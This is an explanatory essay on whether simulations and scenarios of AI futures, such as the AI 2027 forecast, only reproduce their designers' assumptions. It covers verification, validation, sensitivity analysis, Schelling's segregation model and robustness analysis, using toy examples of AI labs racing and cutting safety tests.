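# When simulations of AI futures only return their designers' assumptions

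## Four kinds of simulation and the charge of circularity

A simulation of an AI future applies rules to a set of starting conditions to see what follows. It can be run on a computer, by people around a table, or in writing. Forecasters and researchers use these simulations to think about how fast AI systems will improve once they help to build their successors, whether competing companies will skimp on safety, and what a government will do when a rival pulls ahead. The rules that turn one state of a simulation into the next are its mechanics. Designers have to choose the mechanics before anyone knows how the real events will go, so critics suspect that the results reflect what the designers already believed.

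This suspicion came up throughout the debate over *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people, in 2027. The group published numerical forecasts and code along with the scenario. In an online discussion of those forecasts, one commenter argued that "the assumptions overdetermine the conclusion", so there was little left to gain from refining the ranges of the numbers. The commenter said forecasters should instead test the basic ideas: that AI can set off an explosive improvement in its own software, that AI systems could massively expand factories and chip production, and that Moore's law (the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) will not end.

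One of the forecasters rejected a similar complaint in the same discussion. The forecaster replied that the model did not assume a software explosion, because a substantial share of its runs contained none, and in at least a tenth of them superintelligence had not arrived by 2100. The forecaster added that anyone could enter other numbers and get a probability below 50 per cent. A reader elsewhere thought that the design did reveal its designers' assumptions but saw no harm in that, since the team had built the model to formalise its beliefs. But this reader added that the model would not persuade people who had not already accepted the arguments for an early explosion.

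All three could be right. Whether they are depends on which output one has in mind and how the simulation produced it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Each kind of simulation can address the same question. Two companies are close to finishing a powerful AI system, and each has planned six months of safety testing before release. Will they cut the testing short?

In a tabletop exercise, people play the companies, and often a government or the AI systems as well. The designer gives each player a role, some goals and a description of the starting situation. Each turn, the players announce their moves and an umpire (also called a facilitator, adjudicator or white cell) decides the results, which become the starting point for the next turn. The record of the game therefore mixes the players' choices with the umpire's judgments. For example, a player might decide to test for two months instead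 of six, a choice the designer did not write and may not have expected. The accident that follows in the next turn happens because the umpire thought an accident likely. An afternoon of play also yields only one run, so the result depends heavily on who took part.

An agent-based model replaces the players with many simulated actors that follow individual rules. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* that its designer has to specify the attributes of the individuals and how they interact with each other and with their environment. Here the designer might create twenty companies, give each a budget and a testing period, and add a rule that a company cuts its testing by a month if it released later than its rivals in the last round. The computer applies the rule to every company, updates the situation and starts again, perhaps for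 hundreds of rounds. The result is a pattern across the whole population, such as the average testing period after each round, which no line of the program sets.

Feedback equations describe totals rather than individuals. In system dynamics, the designer works with stocks (quantities that build up, such as installed computing power), flows that raise or lower them, and loops through which a stock affects its own flow. Growth models, which come from economics, are similar. They express an output such as research progress as a function of inputs such as researchers and computing power. The designer might suppose that better AI speeds up research, that faster research widens the leader's lead, and that a wider lead pushes the other company to test less. The computer then calculates how much every quantity changes in each small time step, and produces curves and dates. It might show the testing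 period dropping below one month in March of the third year, but a date that precise comes from the arithmetic and doesn't reflect how well anyone knows the inputs.

In a written scenario, the mechanics are the author's judgement of what would happen next. The inputs are the author's views about trends, organisations and motives, sometimes together with results from the other kinds of simulation; *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and comments from experts. The author works forward month by month and writes a story, or a few branches of one. *AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on government policy. The product is easy to grasp and rich in detail, but a reader cannot easily tell which details matter to the outcome. In the discussion of *thoughts on ai 2027*, for example, one participant doubted the large part that humanoid robots play in the story, since the world already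 has billions of human-shaped beings who can follow instructions. The same participant still expected a superintelligence to build a fully automated economy with machines of other shapes, so the humanoid robots could apparently be replaced without changing the plot.

### Where assumptions enter

Designers make choices at seven points, and any of these choices can determine the answer to the testing question before the simulation starts or after it ends.

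- The choice of actors. With two companies and no regulator, nobody in the simulation can order a longer test.
- The permitted moves. If the companies have no way to sign an agreement, the lack of agreements in the results tells the reader nothing.
- The parameters, meaning the numbers in the mechanics. One of them here is how far an extra month of testing lowers the chance of an accident.
- The umpire's rulings. These do the work in a game that parameters do in an equation, but an umpire often makes them on the spot. An umpire who believes that agreements between rivals collapse will tend to let them collapse.
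- The starting conditions. A company with a long lead can afford to test, and a company that is level with its rival may feel that it cannot. Another participant in the discussion of *thoughts on ai 2027* defended a lead of a couple of months as a reasonable guess: even if the race was close at the time, regression to the mean would restore such a lead within a few years.
- The stopping rule. If every run goes on until the first accident, every run ends in an accident.
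- The selection of runs to report. Out of a thousand runs, or ten games, the designer may describe the most typical, the most alarming or the most instructive.

A written scenario is an extreme case of selection, because readers see only one of the paths the author thought possible. One participant in the same discussion put the median date for artificial general intelligence, the date with even odds on either side, in the second half of 2028, but called the progression in *AI 2027* close to the single most likely course. These views are consistent, but a reader who takes the story's dates for the author's median will place that median too early.

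Uncertainty is easier to model for some of these choices than for others. A designer who is unsure of a parameter can draw it from a range and run the model a thousand times, and the spread of results will reflect that uncertainty. A structural assumption, which is a choice about what exists in the model and how the parts are connected, usually stays the same in every run, so the spread doesn't reflect uncertainty about it. The commenter made this point about parameter ranges, and I think it is the most useful part of the complaint.

 

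Careful designers can also disagree about a simulation's structure. Feldkamp and colleagues describe attempts to use language models to turn written descriptions into simulations. For business process diagrams, the text has to yield one unambiguous sequence of steps, but for feedback diagrams, researchers accept that the same text can yield several valid models. Two designers who read the same description of the AI industry could therefore draw different feedback loops and get different futures without either making a mistake.

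### Three strengths of the charge

Circularity, in the strict sense, means presenting a designer's assumption as a finding. Suppose the briefing for a tabletop exercise tells the players that the company that tests longest will lose its investors. If the organisers then report that companies lose investors by being cautious, they are restating their own briefing, and the only remedy is to withdraw the finding.

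A milder version of the charge concerns outputs that follow from an input by an obvious step. The rule for the twenty companies lets testing periods fall but never rise, so as long as some company lags in each round, the average can only go down. This is clear without running the simulation. Written scenarios contain such steps too. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario is good news for protection against biological weapons, because governments will face hard security questions when AI masters hacking, so some regulation may be in place by the time it masters bioweapon production. That conclusion nearly follows from assuming that hacking comes first and that governments respond to it. The inference is sound enough, but it depends mainly on the order of events, and that order needs evidence.

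Other outputs take real calculation but follow only from inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a model assumes that each month of testing lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, and that a company loses five per cent of its market for each month of delay. The companies in the model may well cut their testing. If the two numbers were swapped, they might extend it. The designer has not written the result into the model, and it may be surprising, but it is no more reliable than the two numbers.

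Only restatement is strictly circular. A conclusion that follows from premises is an ordinary deduction, and whether it can also be new information is a separate question. Untested inputs are still the most common fault, because few designers write their answer directly into the rules, but anyone who simulates an unprecedented event has to assume values for some quantities that no one has measured.

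In the dispute over *AI 2027*, the forecaster's reply succeeds against the strict charge of circularity if some runs contain no software explosion, because the model then does more than restate a belief in one. The reply does not answer the charge that the inputs are untested. A sceptic can enter other numbers and get a different answer, but this confirms how much the result depends on the numbers. A sceptic who rejects the way the model connects them cannot express that objection by changing the inputs.

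### Verification, validation and calibration

Modellers distinguish three kinds of checking, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a designer wants a model in which the speed of AI research grows by 10 per cent a month.

Verification means checking that the program or game does what its designer intended. If the speed is meant to grow by 10 per cent a month, then after twelve months it should be 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times its starting value. If the program returns 2.2, it is probably adding 10 per cent of the original value each month instead of compounding. In a game, verification means checking that the umpire followed the rule book.

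Errors of this sort can matter a good deal. After two outside critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, examined one of the models behind *AI 2027*, its makers corrected bugs and revised other weak points. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that these changes moved one forecaster's median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI system far faster and cheaper than human programmers, from August 2027 to November 2029. The shift reflects both corrected errors and improvements to the method, so verification accounts for only part of it.

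Calibration means setting parameters so that the model fits known data. If records show that research speed doubled in seven months, the designer replaces the 10 per cent with 10.4, which produces that doubling. But a good fit does not show that the model's structure is right. In one model, every doubling might take seven months. In another, the first takes seven months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Three doublings take 21 months in the steady model and 19 in the accelerating one, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. The two models can therefore both fit the past data, even though ten doublings take 70 months in the first and about 46 in the second, a difference of two years.

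Validation means checking that the simulation represents the world well enough for a stated use. The designer could calibrate the model on one year of records and compare its output with the next year's records, which were not used to set the parameters. At 10.4 per cent a month, research should become about 3.3 times as fast in that year. If the records show a rise of only 50 per cent, the model is unfit for forecasts a year ahead, even if the program runs without errors. It might still be useful for teaching students how compounding works. Validation can also start before the program is finished. Feldkamp and colleagues cite the simulation researcher Balci's view that checking belongs in every stage of a study and that a conceptual model can be validated too. This matters for games and written scenarios, which may have no code to run.

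Simulations of AI futures are hard to validate because the events that matter most are unprecedented. Past data can show how quickly AI systems improved at programming tasks, but not how a government behaves when it believes a rival is months away from superintelligence, because no government has been in that position. Some of the central quantities are hard to observe even now. *AI 2027* treats its own figure for how much AI speeds up AI research, one of its most important quantities, as an educated guess.

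The events also happen only once. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance on a hundred different days can check that figure by counting the wet ones, but a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence arriving by a certain year has a single outcome, which can't refute the figure either way. Earlier and smaller predictions, about investment or test scores, can be checked more often, though a model can get these right and still go wrong where the AI systems begin to behave in new ways.

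People also react to forecasts. *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that readers broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, whether or not it was meant as one, and as a warning about competition with China. It cites an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice-president, indicated that he had read the scenario. If a scenario about a race persuades officials to race, it helps cause what it describes, but if it persuades them to slow down, it may turn out false because they took it seriously. Comparing the scenario with later events would therefore measure its influence as well as its accuracy.

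*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers part of this criticism by comparing the project to wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which cannot predict a war precisely but can leave people better prepared and less surprised. That is a legitimate use, but it needs a different kind of validation, which would test whether people who had read the scenario or played the game prepared better than people who had not.

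## When a conclusion drawn from assumptions is still news

If a simulation only works out what follows from its designer's assumptions, it is hard to see what the designer could learn by running it. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades, mostly with physics and economics in mind.

### Argument or experiment

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that a computer simulation is an argument, with premises and a conclusion. The example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling on a thread and swings while somebody pushes it at regular intervals. Two premises state the gum's angle and angular speed at the start. Two more state how to get from one moment to the next, a short time Δt later:

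- new angle = old angle + Δt × old speed
- new speed = old speed + Δt × old acceleration

Gravity, friction and the push determine the acceleration. The computer applies these two rules repeatedly, and the conclusion is the resulting list of angles and speeds. A real computer rounds its numbers (when it adds 10^10 and 10^−10, it may return 10^10), so Beisbart claims only that the conclusion holds approximately. If the premises are idealisations that nobody believes, the argument shows only how the gum would move if they were true.

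Forecasters of AI often draw their inputs at random and run a model thousands of times. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that this kind of exercise is inference, which transforms what one already knows, and not discovery, which requires contact with the thing under study. They hold this even though nobody knows in advance how the draws will fall. They illustrate the method by estimating π/4 as the average of √(1 − x²) over random values of x between 0 and 1. In one series, a hundred values gave 0.816 and ten thousand gave 0.78505, against a true value of 0.78540. Their random numbers came from a formula, but a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter would have worked just as well, and the estimate would not have taught anyone about the wheel or the counter. By the same reasoning, a thousand runs of an AI forecast explore one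 set of premises more thoroughly but are not a thousand observations of AI.

The opposing camp compares simulations to experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a strong version, in which simulations literally are experiments, and several weaker ones. Eric Winsberg argues that simulation techniques become credible through years of successful use, much as laboratory instruments do. Modellers sometimes choose equations because their errors cancel errors in the calculation, so defending each premise separately would make little sense. Wendy Parker borrows a test from the philosophy of experiment and asks how unlikely a simulation's output would have been if the hypothesis were false.

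Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, partly agrees with them. Economists do experiment on their models, by changing an assumption and seeing what happens. But a model of a market consists of mathematics, while a laboratory market contains people who trade. A model's results can surprise the economist who built it, but they can still be traced back to what went into the model. People in a laboratory market can also "confound" the economist by behaving in ways that no existing theory explains. Florian Boge, in *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, takes another middle position and calls simulations surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system.

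The two camps are closer than they appear. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, accepts that a simulation contains no information about the world beyond what its assumptions already imply. The camps disagree about what justifies believing the output. On the argument view, the justification is that the premises are true and the steps are sound, while on the experimental view the method's track record also counts, sometimes for more.

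Parker gives the example of Jane, who knows nothing about meteorology. Jane learns from a comparison website that one forecasting system is nearly always right to within a few degrees, then reads that it predicts 22 °C for tomorrow. She now has good reason to believe something new about the weather, though she has seen none of the measurements behind the forecast. Parker calls this higher-order evidence, or evidence that other evidence exists. A forecast of superintelligence can't have a track record like this because the event happens only once, so a reader has to examine the premises. The argument view therefore suits simulations of AI futures rather well, though it may be a poor account of weather forecasting.

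### How deduction can inform

How a valid argument can tell anyone something new is a puzzle older than computers, and in the early 1970s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called it the "scandal of deduction". On the usual theory, a statement carries information by ruling out possibilities, and the conclusion of a valid argument rules out nothing that the premises had not already ruled out. Every mathematical proof would then be uninformative, which is absurd. Hintikka resolved this by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is what a statement rules out once somebody has traced all its consequences. Surface information depends on which possibilities people have so far recognised as contradictory. A deduction can increase surface information but leaves depth information unchanged.

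Beisbart and Norton mention the square root of 234,398, which the rules of arithmetic fix at about 484.147. Almost nobody who knows those rules knows the number. For Beisbart, a conclusion can count as new if the person did not believe it before. Parker sets a stricter standard for "genuinely new" knowledge. By that standard, someone who already knows their height (1.8 metres), their weight (75.5 kilograms) and the formula for body mass index gains no new knowledge by working out that the index is 23.3. Beisbart's sense is the relevant one for a designer deciding whether a simulation is worth running, because a designer can learn a great deal from consequences that their assumptions already implied.

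Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) name simulations of this kind in the title of their paper on computer models of evolving creatures, *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*. A reader can follow each step of an ordinary thought experiment from the imagined situation to the conclusion. The conclusion of an opaque one follows just as strictly, but nobody can see how without systematic study.

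Beisbart and Norton do not think that opacity disqualifies an argument. They point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, for which a computer solved about 100,000 optimisation problems. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could not vouch for all of it. Hales and colleagues completed a fully computer-checked version in 2014. But opacity does make a conclusion harder to challenge. A reader who dislikes the conclusion of an ordinary thought experiment can look for the faulty step, whereas with a simulation somebody first has to find out which rules produced the result, perhaps by removing them one at a time.

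### Mild preferences and segregated neighbourhoods

The best-known example of a consequence that isn't obvious comes from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when members of two groups choose where to live according to who their neighbours are. Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model* describes a common version. Each cell of a grid is a house. About a tenth of the houses are empty, and red and blue agents occupy the rest in roughly equal numbers. An agent's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding cells. Agents with too few neighbours of their own colour are unhappy and move to an empty house.

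Suppose everyone wants at least a third of their neighbours to share their colour. If all eight neighbouring houses are occupied, each agent needs at least three neighbours of the same colour. In a random mixture each neighbour is equally likely to be red or blue, so the chance of having two or fewer is 37/256, or about 14 per cent. About six agents in seven are therefore content before anyone moves.

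In Schelling's segregation model, one agent's move can make a neighbour want to move too. Suppose agents want at least 33 per cent of their neighbours to share their colour, and a red agent has three red neighbours out of eight, or 37.5 per cent. If one of the three is unhappy and leaves its house empty, the agent has two red neighbours out of seven, or 29 per cent, and wants to leave as well. Movers stay only where they find enough of their own colour, and their arrival makes those places more uniform. In Homo Deus Lab's online demonstration, *Schelling Segregation Model*, agents with a 33 per cent threshold end up with neighbours who are, on average, about 72 per cent their own colour.

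People who retell this result usually compare the 72 per cent with the 33, which slightly exaggerates it. The 33 per cent is the minimum each agent accepts, and a random mixture already gives an average of 50. The agents' moves add the other 22 points, which is still a striking rise in a population where every agent would have been happy in a minority.

A stronger preference for similar neighbours does not always lead to more segregation. An agent who wants three-quarters of its neighbours to be like itself needs six out of eight, and in a random mixture about 86 per cent of agents fall short. Most empty houses are then no better than the one the agent has just left. In American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation*, Brian Hayes reports that agents with high thresholds never settled into a segregated pattern in the runs Hayes tried, but cautions that a larger grid might behave differently.

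Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can be enough to divide a city sharply. An observer therefore can't infer from the division alone that residents are hostile to each other, though that inference might have seemed sound before Schelling. He drew the general lesson that one usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern.

The lesson also applies to anyone who looks at the same city and concludes that mild preferences divided it. Schelling himself listed the practices of organisations as well as individual choices among the causes of segregation. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who admires the model, writes in *The Schelling Model* (2012) that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. The model's agents can move into any empty house, but in American cities lenders refused mortgages, and property deeds barred buyers by race.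 To show that preferences caused the segregation of Chicago, a researcher would need evidence of what its residents wanted, who moved and who was turned away, which the model cannot provide.

### Four outputs that carry information

Schelling's result proves that something is possible, which is useful when somebody has claimed it isn't. Suppose an official believes that only reckless companies would cut short the safety testing of a powerful AI system. One clear run of a model in which every company would prefer long tests, but all of them end up with short ones, is enough to refute that belief as a general rule. It doesn't show how likely real companies are to behave this way, and a critic can still reply that the model's conditions never occur together in practice.

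A simulation can also expose a contradiction among its assumptions. For example, a scenario might assume that the computing power used to train AI triples every year, spending on it doubles, and the price of a unit of computing falls by a quarter. Each figure may sound reasonable alone, but at least one must be wrong, because twice the money at three-quarters of the price buys only about 2.7 times as much computing. After five years, the companies in the scenario would be using 243 times the original amount of computing but would have paid for only about 135 times. We can find this contradiction without any data about AI. An author can miss a conflict like this through many pages of a written scenario, which is a good reason to turn scenarios into equations, even crude ones.

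Other models have a threshold at which behaviour changes. The mathematician Richard Elwes describes a version of Schelling's city in which a very large number of people live around a circle. Elwes, George Barmpalias and Andy Lewis-Pye proved that when each resident takes many neighbours into account, the circle hardly changes if people want less than about 35 per cent of those neighbours to share their colour. Just above that figure, people sort into very long stretches of one colour. The stretches then get shorter as the demand rises towards 50 per cent. A designer who had tried only 20 and 30 per cent would have concluded that preferences make no difference. The threshold may be different in another design, however. *Schelling Segregation Model* reports that on a grid, 30 per cent is enough to produce sharply separated clusters.

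A threshold can show which policies have any chance of changing what an AI company does. Suppose again that a month of testing lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point and costs the company five per cent of its market. If the accident would cost the company L and its market is worth M, another month pays only when 0.01 × L is greater than 0.05 × M, that is, when L is more than five times M. A company whose market is all it has cannot lose that much, so on these numbers it will never extend the test out of self-interest, however clearly it understands the danger. Better information about accidents would therefore not slow it down. Both numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what somebody would have to measure.

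Finally, analysts can use a model to rank its inputs by how much they affect the result. In the computing scenario, starting with ten per cent more computing power gives ten per cent more after five years. Raising the yearly growth factor by ten per cent gives 61 per cent more, because the difference compounds. A forecaster with limited time should probably study the growth factor first, unless the starting amount is much less certain. If analysts know the growth factor to within one per cent but the starting amount only to within a factor of two, the starting amount matters more. The ranking also holds only if the model's rules are right, and testing those means changing them.

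### Measuring surprise

A designer can measure how much they learned from a run by writing down the probability p of each possible result before it starts. The surprise of the result that occurs, in bits, is −log2(p). A result the designer gave a probability of 95 per cent yields about 0.07 bits, one given 50 per cent yields exactly 1 bit, and one given 5 per cent yields about 4.3 bits.

The same numbers can help a designer decide whether to run a model. A designer who is 95 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question can expect to learn 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3, or about 0.29 bits, from the run. A designer with no idea can expect to learn one bit. A perfect reasoner would already be certain of every consequence of the assumptions and would learn nothing, so the measure depends on the designer's limits as much as on the model's merits, and it differs from person to person. According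 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Parke makes a similar point against Morgan, that simulations often surprise researchers because they can't foresee every consequence and frequently work with code that other people wrote.

Parke's second reason is also a warning, because bugs can produce surprising results too. Suppose a correct program has a 5 per cent chance of producing a certain result, one program in ten has a serious bug, and a quarter of these bugs would produce the same result. Then about 36 per cent of the programs that give this result have a bug (0.025 out of 0.070). The more surprising the result, the more reason the designer has to check the code before reporting it.

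Even when the code is right, the bits measure what the designer has learned about the model. In the testing example, a designer who expected companies to extend their tests would be surprised that they never do. The surprise would be just as large if the five per cent loss of market were a wild guess, and the run gives no evidence about whether it is. The measure also ignores importance, so an unexpected detail about office locations can score as many bits as an unexpected war.

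### Games with people are only partly deduction

The argument view fits a computer program because the program and its inputs contain every premise. A game with human players is different, since the players bring knowledge and habits that are not in the rules. In Beisbart and Norton's terms, such a game involves some discovery, because the organisers observe real people.

Morgan illustrates the difference with a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin gave each student a card with a price limit for buying or selling, taken from a standard model of supply and demand, and let them bargain freely. The model predicted a single price and volume of trade, but the students traded more, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium. He could find this discrepancy only because the rules let the students depart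 from the prediction. Morgan warns that an experimenter who constrains participants too tightly gets "over-tamed" behaviour and learns no more from it than from a model.

A tabletop exercise about AI can also return only its designer's assumptions if the briefing tells the players how their characters think. If players can decide that for themselves, one who used to run a safety team might propose that the two rival companies pay for a joint test, which the designer hadn't thought of. The organisers would then learn something about what an experienced person would try, though only in an afternoon's game with no real money at stake. The umpire decides whether the joint test succeeds, and that ruling is another assumption.

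## Changing the rules to see which conclusions depend on them

An organiser who doubts an umpire's ruling can replay the game with the opposite ruling and see whether the ending changes. This kind of check needs no data about the future, because it only compares the simulation with altered versions of itself.

In a simple game, two labs are developing a powerful AI system. Each lab chooses "race" or "careful" in each of three turns, so a game contains six choices. Disaster follows if at least three of the six are "race". Suppose people play the game 40 times and 28 games (70 per cent) end in disaster. The organisers may be tempted to report that competition drives labs to ruin.

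### What coin-flipping would produce

They should first work out what would have happened if the players had flipped coins. Six coins can fall in 64 ways, and 42 of these contain at least three "race" choices (20 contain exactly three, 15 contain four, six contain five and one contains six), so 66 per cent of games would end in disaster. This is the game's random-play baseline, the share of disasters the rules produce when chance picks the moves. In a set of 40 coin-flip games, the share would typically differ from 66 per cent by about 7.5 points (the standard error, √(0.656 × 0.344 / 40)). The players' 70 per cent is only about four points away, so nobody could tell their total apart from coin-flipping.

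If the organisers raise the threshold to five "race" choices, coin-flipping produces disaster in only 7 cases out of 64, or 11 per cent. Twenty-eight disasters in 40 games would then show that the players raced more often than chance, though this would still only reflect how they play under these rules. At a threshold of two, coin-flipping produces disaster in 89 per cent of cases, and 28 disasters would be surprisingly few. The same total can therefore suggest recklessness, caution or neither, depending on the threshold the designer chose.

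Totals can also hide a pattern. If both labs always raced in 28 games and never raced in the other 12, the total would again be 28, but coin flips would make every move in a game the same in only 2 of 64 games on average. The organisers should compare both the moves and the endings with chance.

The baseline also depends on the list of moves. Suppose the designer splits "race" into "race by hiring" and "race by skipping tests", and either one counts towards disaster. A player who picks at random from the three options now races two times out of three, and random play ends in disaster in 90 per cent of games, even though no rule about the danger of racing has changed.

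### Deleting a rule, or handing the rules to an opponent

Suppose the briefing also warns that any lab falling behind will lose its funding. The organisers can delete that sentence and run another 40 games. If the new players race much less, the warning probably caused much of the racing, and the original result was close to a restatement of the briefing.

Climate scientists use deletion in the same way. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* describes control runs that leave out the warming effect of added carbon dioxide. Without it, the models typically cannot reproduce the observed rise of about 1 °C in global temperature, which counts against explanations that rely only on the sun or on natural variability. If the models had warmed just as much without the added carbon dioxide, their match with the observed rise would not have been evidence that carbon dioxide caused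 it.

Removing one rule at a time can hide the influence of two rules that have the same effect. If the briefing also warns that the slower lab will be bought by its rival, players may keep racing when the organisers remove either that warning or the one about funding, but not both. The organisers would conclude that neither warning matters, although the racing might stop if they removed both.

A designer is also unlikely to think of deleting an assumption that seems obvious. Someone with opposing views may spot it at once, so letting that person rewrite the rules is a tougher test. In the two-lab game, a sceptic might think the world can absorb a good deal of racing and set the threshold at five. Coin-flip play then gives 11 per cent, compared with the designer's 66, and a threshold of four gives 34. The designer and the sceptic have learned that much of their dispute is about how much racing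 the world can withstand, which neither may have stated before.

A sceptic can choose rules that produce the conclusion they want as easily as the designer did. It helps if the two first agree on which conclusion to test, then replace the designer's rules with the sceptic's one at a time, noting when the conclusion changes. If it never changes, the designer has a stronger case than any number of repeats under the original rules could provide.

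### One parameter at a time, or all of them together

If a rule contains a number, modellers can vary the number instead of deleting the rule. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) separates uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, and sensitivity analysis then divides that uncertainty among the inputs so that researchers know which to study further.

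The simplest method is to change one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to its most likely value, then changes one to its lowest and highest plausible values and resets it before changing the next. Any change in the output must then come from the input that was changed, which makes the results easy to explain.

Changing one input at a time can fail badly even when a model has only two inputs. Suppose the chance of disaster is the chance that an AI system has a dangerous flaw multiplied by the chance that testing misses it. The modeller's best guess for each is 10 per cent, which gives a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but either could be as high as 90 per cent. Raising either one alone to 90 per cent gives a risk of 9 per cent, so the modeller reports that the risk stays in single figures. But if both are 90 per cent, the risk is 81 per cent. Statisticians call this an interaction,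 because the joint change adds 80 percentage points while the two separate changes add up to only 16.

A global analysis avoids this by changing the inputs together. The modeller draws both values at random from their ranges, runs the model thousands of times and calculates the output's variance, a measure of its spread. An input's first-order index is the fraction of that variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the input's true value. If each chance in the example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, independently of the other, each accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance and their interaction for the remaining 10. If the modeller sets one range too narrow, that input's share will be too small. Researchers have broken down the variance in a similar way for an intelligence explosion.

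Changing one input at a time misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* shows this with a geometric argument, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. It treats the ranges of three inputs as the sides of a cube, with the best guesses at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of one per cent of the space, so the method leaves at least 99.75 per cent unexplored. That figure overstates the problem a little, since a thousand random points don't fill the space either, but random points do reach regions where several inputs are extreme at once.

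Varying one input at a time is enough if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could establish that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. About a third of the papers nevertheless varied inputs one at a time. The reviewers suggest that this is partly because changing many inputs at once makes programs crash (which also makes it a good way to find bugs), and partly because an honest global analysis may give a range too wide to be useful to whoever paid for the model. They cite the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who define pseudo-science as work in which "uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". A forecaster who narrows the input ranges until an AI model gives a usable date risks meeting that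 definition.

### When different models agree

Changing the numbers in a model does not change its structure. Population biologists had a related problem in the 1960s. A faithful model of an ecosystem would have needed perhaps a hundred equations with hundreds of parameters, many of them impossible to measure. The biologists had to use simple models they knew were partly false, and they needed a way to tell which results came from the biology and which from the simplifications.

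Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. Levins called a result that all of them yield a "robust theorem" and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One example is the result that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. It follows both from a model with two distinct habitats and from one with a continuous range of environments. Both models assume that evolution moves towards the best available outcome and leave out genetics, so Levins added a third with a simple genetic system, which supported the same conclusion.

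Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test. In the standard equation for a population that grows towards a limit K,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

x is the size of the population and r its natural rate of increase. If the limit fluctuates, populations with a high r turn out smaller on average, because a high r also speeds up the crash whenever the population exceeds the limit. Nobody had intended r to mean that. Adding a term −px for losses to predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, for instance, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the original result as a fact.

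In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or if we don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, because it may come from a shared false assumption. Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010) quotes their complaint that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

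The two-lab game illustrates the danger. Disaster becomes more likely as the labs race more, whichever threshold from one to six the designer chooses. That result is robust by Levins's test, while the claim that coin-flipping labs will probably meet disaster is fragile, since it holds only for thresholds up to three. But the robust result holds because all six versions count "race" choices towards disaster. A critic who believes that a reckless third lab would overtake two careful ones would reject every version, and the agreement between the versions would be no reason for the critic to reconsider.

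Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that their analysis treats each model as either true or false, when most useful models are partly both. Let C be the core that all the models share, and V1, V2 and so on the parts that differ. If C implies a result R when combined with each of the variable parts, and those parts cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. They usually don't cover every alternative, but confidence that C implies R should grow as they cover more. Levins described the aim as learning "how much we can get away with not knowing". Biologists use data both to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

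*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) develops this reply with a model of predators and prey. In the model, r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn captured prey into offspring. The average numbers of predators and prey are r/a and m/(ab), so there are rb/m predators per prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the number of predators per prey animal drops by almost half, so a pesticide can leave a farmer with more pests relative to their predators.

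Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. It still holds when they add a limit on the prey population, and also when they cap how much a predator can catch. The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but even a slight limit on the prey removes that prediction.

Weisberg treats finding a result that the models share as only the first step. Analysts must then identify the common structure that produces it, decide what that structure corresponds to in the world, and look for conditions that would stop the structure from producing the result. They can then conclude that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. To apply this conclusion to a particular lake or field, they still have to show that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes.

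Weisberg says any support for the conditional comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system. Ecologists had already used such equations to make correct predictions about populations. Nobody has comparable evidence that a table of moves and pay-offs can represent two labs on the verge of superintelligence, so Weisberg's defence is weaker for simulations of AI futures than for ecology.

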